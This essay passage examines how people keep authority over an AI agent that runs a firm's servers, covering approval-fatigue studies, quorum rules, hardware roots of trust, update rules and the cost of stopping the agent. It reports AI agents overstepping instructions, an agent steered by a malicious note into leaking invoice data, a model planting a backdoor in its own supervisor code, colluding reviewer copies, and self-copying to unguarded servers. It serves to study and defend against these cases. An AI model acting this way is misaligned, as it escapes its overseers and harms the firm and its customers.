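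Showing key holders exactly what they are approving works well when the request is short. European payment rules, for example, require banks to show the payer the amount and the recipient, and to tie the approval to both. "Delete backups on server 12 until Sunday, 18:00" also fits on a small screen. A new model is too large to display, but the screen can show its hash as words, which a manager can compare with a printed sheet from the team that tested the model. The manager still depends on that team's judgement of the model.

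Even an accurate approval screen may not show that permitted steps add up to a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into "report.csv", and the agent's request to send that file to the auditor then looks harmless.

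They tested four displays on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
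| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The last display's advantage over the plain log is uncertain, since the adjusted difference could be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Stating the combined effect also requires a program that tracks where every file came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' program detected 89.2% of violations. If the firm relied on the program's summaries, the program would become part of the trusted computing base (TCB), and managers would get no warning of violations it missed.

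### How carefully people look

An accurate and readable approval screen protects only people who read it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. High approval rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

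Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't protecting their own systems, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most of the requests with an AI reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But in the earlier article, a version of that reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the firm's agent makes such changes all day.

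People can review an AI system's requests better when the question is worth their attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions.

A quorum of inattentive people may be worse than one inattentive person. Suppose each of Guillotine's seven administrators would notice a dangerous request 13.6% of the time, independently, and all seven vote. The request fails only if at least three notice, so it passes about 94% of the time. A single administrator would let it through 86% of the time. The five-of-seven rule is meant to stop a minority from releasing the model, but it also lets five inattentive administrators overrule two who notice the danger. If a single objection suspended the vote until everyone had discussed it, the request would get past all seven without an objection only 36% of the time. However, one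 compromised administrator could then delay any decision.

Asking people to write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. About 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of these, and 15 went through automatically. A group that reviewed each action separately blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreaching actions.

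Other studies help to explain the lapses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files. It attributes 80 of them partly to users who had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts, and 31 to prompts that didn't explain what a command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than trust. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but still didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

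Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, often because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page while supervising.

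The firm should therefore settle routine matters with fixed rules and ask managers only a few questions a week. It could also copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that the servers will never carry out. Airports test their X-ray operators in a similar way, with fake images of weapons. If a manager approves the fake request, the firm learns that the signature isn't much of a safeguard, without putting the backups at risk.

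### Which people are in control

"Human control" can also mean control by people outside the firm. Several parties hold some authority over its servers, and their interests differ.

| Party | What it holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the firm) | The signing key, and its own secure boot keys if it installs them | Set permissions, choose the model, stop the agent |
| Manufacturer | Keys for firmware and attestation | Approve new firmware, vouch for a chip or stop vouching for it |
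| Operator (a cloud provider, if the firm rents) | The building and the host software | Switch machines off, or let someone tamper with them |
| State | Legal power over the others | Order any of them to act, perhaps in secret |

People have argued about this division since the first plans for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). An industry alliance that included Intel, IBM and Microsoft began work on the chip in 1999. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a protected environment for Windows that would use such hardware. Ross Anderson warned that these designs would move control of a PC from its owner to software and media companies, which could lock customers in or delete documents remotely. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing".

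David Safford of IBM replied that the critics had misunderstood the chip, which can't stop a program from running and stays off unless the owner turns it on. He added that it would protect owners from thieves and malicious software. Safford was right about the chip, but Anderson was worried about what others could do with it. If a bank or a film service deals only with computers that attest to running approved software, owners can still run anything else, but they lose the service if they do.

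In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override. A person at the keyboard could make the computer attest that it was running software of the owner's choice, even if it was running something else. Malicious programs couldn't use the override, so the owner would still be protected from them, but outsiders could no longer use attestation against the owner. The override would do little harm on the firm's signing machine, because the owner is also the one checking. But it would make attestation useless to a regulator monitoring an AI developer, because the developer could falsify the evidence. No design can let owners misreport their own machines and also let outsiders rely on the reports, so someone has to choose between them for each use.

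That choice is now a political question for AI chips. In May 2025 US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to ensure that advanced AI chips can report their location. Supporters point to chip smuggling into China and argue that export rules achieve little if nobody can tell where a chip goes after its sale. The expiring operating licences that Petrie and colleagues describe go further, because they could enforce a safety law or a treaty against an unwilling developer.

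China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against adding them, saying that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave the authorities built-in access. A researcher soon found a flaw in it. Reber accepted tools that owners choose to install, such as those that find or wipe a lost phone. In December 2025 NVIDIA confirmed that it had built optional software that lets customers track their chips' locations.

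Reber's objection is strongest against a remote switch with one secret key, since a thief could use that key to stop data centres all over the world. It is weaker against location reporting, which doesn't let anyone stop a chip. Supporters of a switch could divide its key among several governments, but a quorum of them could still act without the owner's consent. Owners can decline optional software, so it avoids these dangers but is a poor defence against smugglers.

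A government's off switch would give the firm an extra way to stop the agent, but the firm wouldn't control it. The government could stop the agent's computer when the staff needed it, and the switch wouldn't help them restrict the agent's permissions or choose its model. Before buying such chips, the firm should find out who can disable them and under which country's law. It should also run the gate and the signing service on ordinary processors without a remote switch, so that its staff keep their authority whatever happens to the AI chips.

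## Whether human authority survives updates and more capable AI

Staff can have full authority when they install the gate and the signing service but lose it over the following years. They will have to repair both programs, the agent will get more capable models, and the firm will probably give the agent more of the work.

### Who may change the root

If nobody can change a root of trust, nobody can fix its flaws. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, gives the example of the YubiKey, a small device that stores login keys. Nobody can update its firmware after manufacture, so when a flaw in its Infineon component became public in 2024, owners who wanted a full fix had to replace the device.

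Whoever authorises changes to a root of trust controls it. In February 2022, hackers got into the management network of the satellite company Viasat. According to the company, they used legitimate management commands to remotely overwrite the memory of customers' modems. *The Missing Middle* (2024), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that 30,000 modems had to be replaced because no firmware update could repair them.

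The firm can avoid this on its signing machine by accepting updates only from a disc that two managers have signed and carried into the locked room. That works because only the firm has a claim to the machine.

The plan for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees is harder, because rival states might share control of the same chips. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, a guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, had approved it. An update could also change the rules for accepting later updates. Suppose that seven governments hold keys and any five can approve an update. Three valid updates could then go as follows:

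1. Five governments remove the other two and lower the requirement to three of the remaining five.
2. Three of those five remove the other two and lower it to two of three.
3. Two of those three remove the third and let either of them act alone.

Either of the last two governments can now rewrite the rules on every chip, even though the processors checked every signature correctly. The three governments that got past the second step needed only two others to approve the first step, and those two may not have noticed the clause in a long security update.

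Requiring all seven to approve any change to the approval rule would prevent this. But if each government were unavailable a tenth of the time, independently, all seven would be available only 0.9^7, or 48%, of the time. One government could also block a needed change by refusing to sign. The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software, instead requires a new set of keys to be signed by a set number of the old key holders and a set number of the new ones. This stops the old holders from installing keys that nobody can use, but they can still choose bad successors.

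Another option is to put the code that counts approvals in a separate component that ordinary updates can't alter. Any faults in that component would then be permanent, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale. It is much easier to manage at that scale, because a complete proof of correctness is realistic for a few hundred lines of code that check signatures and count five approvals.

To guard against faults in the hardware that runs that code, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. If each processor independently gave a wrong answer 1% of the time, at least two would be wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. Petrie and Aarne warn that extra processors may give a saboteur more chances to stop the chip from working.

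### When AI writes its own supervisor

AI systems already write, test and review code that other systems rely on. Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche and its proof, and Anthropic helped write the fix for the EDK II flaw. AI has also found faults in seL4 and Lean's kernel. In Claude Code, an AI reviewer now handles most approvals that people used to give.

The firm could also ask its agent to maintain the gate, since the agent knows the servers and can fix a bug in minutes. But if its model misreads the rule about backups when it acts, it may misread the rule the same way when it writes the code to enforce it. A model with bad intentions, or one misled by an attacker, could deliberately add a backdoor.

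In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested ways to get useful code from a model that might insert a backdoor. In one method, a weaker model that they trusted scored each program for suspicion, and people inspected the most suspicious programs. A second copy of the stronger model might judge better, but it might also recognise a signal from the first copy and let the backdoor through. The firm has the same choice between a weaker reviewer and one that may collude, and it can test either by planting known faults in the code.

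AI reviewers are more dependable at finding faults than at ruling them out. Two results in cryptography show why. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic researchers had used a Claude model to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check the HAWK result by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check, because even a Lean proof often needs an expert to confirm that the theorem is worded correctly.

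If an AI reviewer finds a request that makes the gate permit a forbidden deletion, staff can try it on a test machine, but they can't check a report that the gate has no faults the same way. The agent's model can therefore safely object to a change in the trusted code, but its approval shouldn't count.

Approval needs checks that don't depend on the agent:

- People write the specification, including who may sign orders, and the agent can't edit it.
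- An AI may write the proof, but proof checkers on a machine the agent doesn't administer have to accept it.
- Two such machines build the program from source and compare the results.
- The signing service repeats these checks before it signs a new version of the gate.

The last of these follows a practice that Unmitigated Risk describes in GoodKey, a service that issues certificates. One component checks that a client's hardware is genuine, and the component that signs the certificate repeats the check rather than relying on the first result.

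If the agent had written a backdoor into the source, a matching build would reproduce it. So it is the human specification and the proof that keep the agent from deciding how its own supervisor behaves.

People should also read the code, and that limits how often the code can change. At 200 lines an hour, reading a 3,000-line signing service takes 15 hours. The firm has time to do that once a year, but if the agent rewrote the service every week, reading it would take 780 hours a year.

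### Faster attacks and faster repairs

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes their letter, which described "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the companies expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, but wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Several signatories sell AI models or security services, so they have a commercial interest in both claims.

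There is good evidence that AI can help both attackers and defenders. AI found the 18-year-old flaw in EDK II that people had missed, and an attacker's AI could have found it too. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. The proofs that Claude wrote for 123 libraries offer more protection than individual repairs, because a correct proof rules out every fault of the kind it covers.

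Which effect is stronger depends on how long a repair takes to reach a machine. Starting from the day defenders discover a flaw, let W be the time they need to write a repair, D the time it takes to install, and A the time attackers need to exploit the flaw. The machine is then exposed for

max(0, W + D − A).

As an invented example, suppose W was 3 months and A was 18 months before AI, and AI cuts both to a tenth.

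| Type of code | Installation time (D) | Exposure before AI | Exposure with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself | 3 days | None | None |
| Server firmware | 9 months | None | 7.5 months |
| Code fixed in a chip | Never | From month 18 until replacement | From about month 2 until replacement |

AI helps attackers and defenders equally in this example, but the owners of firmware that is slow to update are still much worse off. AI can write a fix in an afternoon, but computer makers still have to test it on each model and operators have to restart their servers. Exploit code for the EDK II flaw, for instance, was public while many servers were still unpatched.

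Unmitigated Risk quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi's suggestion that AI may make vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, which is a premise of his argument rather than a measurement. The blog argues that even at 10 times, owners who could once leave unnecessary code in place for five years may now have about six months to remove it.

Attackers probably have the advantage for now against firmware already in use. AI could favour defenders on hardware not yet built, because they can search the start-up code for flaws and prove it correct before building it permanently into the chip, while errors are still easy to correct. The firm can't wait for that hardware, so it has to protect the machines it already has.

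### When the cryptography gets old

Nearly every mechanism in a root of trust depends on signatures that nobody can forge, including secure boot, TPM quotes, the staff's orders, and the updates that would repair any of these. Requiring a quorum of signers doesn't help if the signature algorithm fails, because someone who can forge one holder's signature can forge every holder's.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so formally verifying a program wouldn't remove them. A perfectly verified signing service that used an affected algorithm would implement it correctly but still have its weaknesses.

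The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but outsiders can't yet tell which chips are affected. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is serious for a root of trust that supervises AI, because cryptographers used to assume that the supervised system couldn't do original cryptographic research.

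The replacement algorithms may also become less secure over time. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the method poses no practical threat, but that the company was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI say their undisclosed findings are unrelated to this research.

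A firm that wants to change algorithms has to do it before anyone can break the old one, because the update that installs the new algorithm carries an old signature. During the change, many systems accept an order if

the old signature is valid or the new signature is valid,

so an attacker has to break only the weaker algorithm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, makes the general point that authentication becomes secure only when no vulnerable anchor remains. Requiring both signatures is safer, but this works only once every server can check the new kind.

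Some hardware will never be able to check post-quantum signatures, such as a chip whose checking code is in read-only memory. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only two older public-key algorithms. A small chip may also lack the memory for the new signatures, which are 4,627 bytes in the strongest version of ML-DSA, compared with 384 for a 3,072-bit RSA key. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the NSA advises buying systems with spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, and planning to replace equipment where necessary.

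From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to remove as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible. A server bought today could easily still be running then.

For start-up code, designers can use signatures that depend only on a hash function. In the simplest version, the signer creates two secret strings for each bit of the message, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all the strings. To sign a message, the signer reveals the string that matches each bit. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed strings and comparing the results with the published hashes.

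Each key is safe to use only once. Signing both 01 and 10 with the same key reveals all four strings, so anyone could then sign 00 or 11. LMS and XMSS, two schemes that NIST has approved for signing firmware, combine many one-time keys under one public key. The signing device has to track which keys it has used, and it might use one twice if staff restored it from an old backup. The schemes suit firmware, which needs few signatures, better than permits that the firm renews hourly on every server.

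The firm can also put the root on a part that people can replace by hand. Petrie and Aarne describe the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a plug-in card that handles a server's management and security and can be replaced without replacing the motherboard. Software can't swap the card, so authority over this kind of update depends on which people may enter the server room.

### A stop control that nobody can afford to use

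Suppose the firm solves all these problems, and its stop control is proven correct, cryptographically sound and reliable. Three years after hand-off, the agent runs 2,000 servers with settings that nobody else understands, and the engineers who used to run them have left. One night the managers see signs that the agent is leaking customers' data.

Let p be the probability that the leak is real, L the loss that stopping the agent would prevent and C the cost of stopping it. If the managers consider only money, they should stop the agent when

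p × L > C, or p > C / L.

Suppose a leak would cost the firm $2 million and stopping the agent would cost $200,000. The people overseeing the agent should stop it if they think the leak is at least 10% likely. If the firm has become so dependent on the agent that stopping it would cost $3 million, they would leave it running even if they were certain of the leak, because stopping it would cost more than the leak itself.

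The firm's stop control still meets the definition of authoritative, because it can stop the agent whatever the agent does, but the managers no longer have a reason to use it. One could object that using any control has drawbacks, and that a hospital still controls its electricity supply although it would almost never switch it off. But the hospital has generators and no reason to suspect that the electricity is harming it.

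A firm can become dependent on an agent without the agent planning it. Each time the agent takes over a job and does it well, the firm has less reason to keep a person who can do that job. A better stop control wouldn't help, because stopping the agent would still disrupt the rest of the business.

The firm can keep C down, and get a realistic figure for it, by stopping the agent for a day every quarter and having engineers run the servers. The gate can also offer partial stops, such as refusing deletions while still allowing restarts. But if the firm keeps four of the twenty engineers the agent could replace, it gives up a fifth of the salary savings, while its competitors may not. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers would typically consider even a 1% to 2% cost increase significant, though they might accept 5% to comply with regulation.

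People can also act too late even when the losses from stopping an AI system would be acceptable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

### The same model on other machines

Even if the root on the agent's machine is perfect and stopping the agent is easy, the same model may also run on machines without such a root, because its developer sells access to thousands of customers or because someone has stolen the weights.

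The firm's root of trust still protects its servers when someone else has a copy of the model's weights. A copy running elsewhere has no valid permits, so the executor refuses its commands. But someone with the weights can privately search for text that misleads the firm's agent, then put that text in a file the agent will read. This makes the agent less reliable, though the gate's fixed rules work as before. The firm's authority therefore covers what happens on its servers, but not copies of the model running elsewhere.

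What the firm can do about a copy depends on how it got out. If the agent copied itself to another of the firm's servers, the firm left a route open and can close it. If a thief took the weights from the firm, encryption and attestation might have prevented the theft, but no component in the firm's building can recall the copy. If the developer sells the model to others, no safeguard has failed, because the firm never had authority over the machines those customers use. Only the developer, the machines' owners or a government can stop them.

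| Event | Type of problem | Who could prevent it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code has a permanent fault | Engineering failure | Chip makers, with proofs before manufacture and replaceable parts |
| An update quietly weakens the approval rule | Engineering failure | Designers, by keeping ordinary updates away from the rule |
| The agent writes a backdoor into the gate | Engineering failure | Staff, with their own specification and independent checks |
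| A chip can't change a broken algorithm | Engineering failure | Buyers, by choosing hardware they can replace |
| The agent copies itself to an unguarded server | Engineering failure | Staff, by controlling every machine that can run it |
| Stopping the agent costs more than the harm | Loss of authority | Managers, by paying for people who can take over |
| Other organisations run the same model | Limit of the firm's authority | Developers and governments, through contracts, laws or treaties |
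| Key holders give their authority to the AI | Loss of authority | The key holders themselves |

Key holders might deliberately give away their authority. If they find that the agent's recommendations are nearly always right, they could write a program that signs all of them. A designer can prevent this by requiring someone to press a button on the signing machine, but can't prevent key holders from pressing it out of habit.
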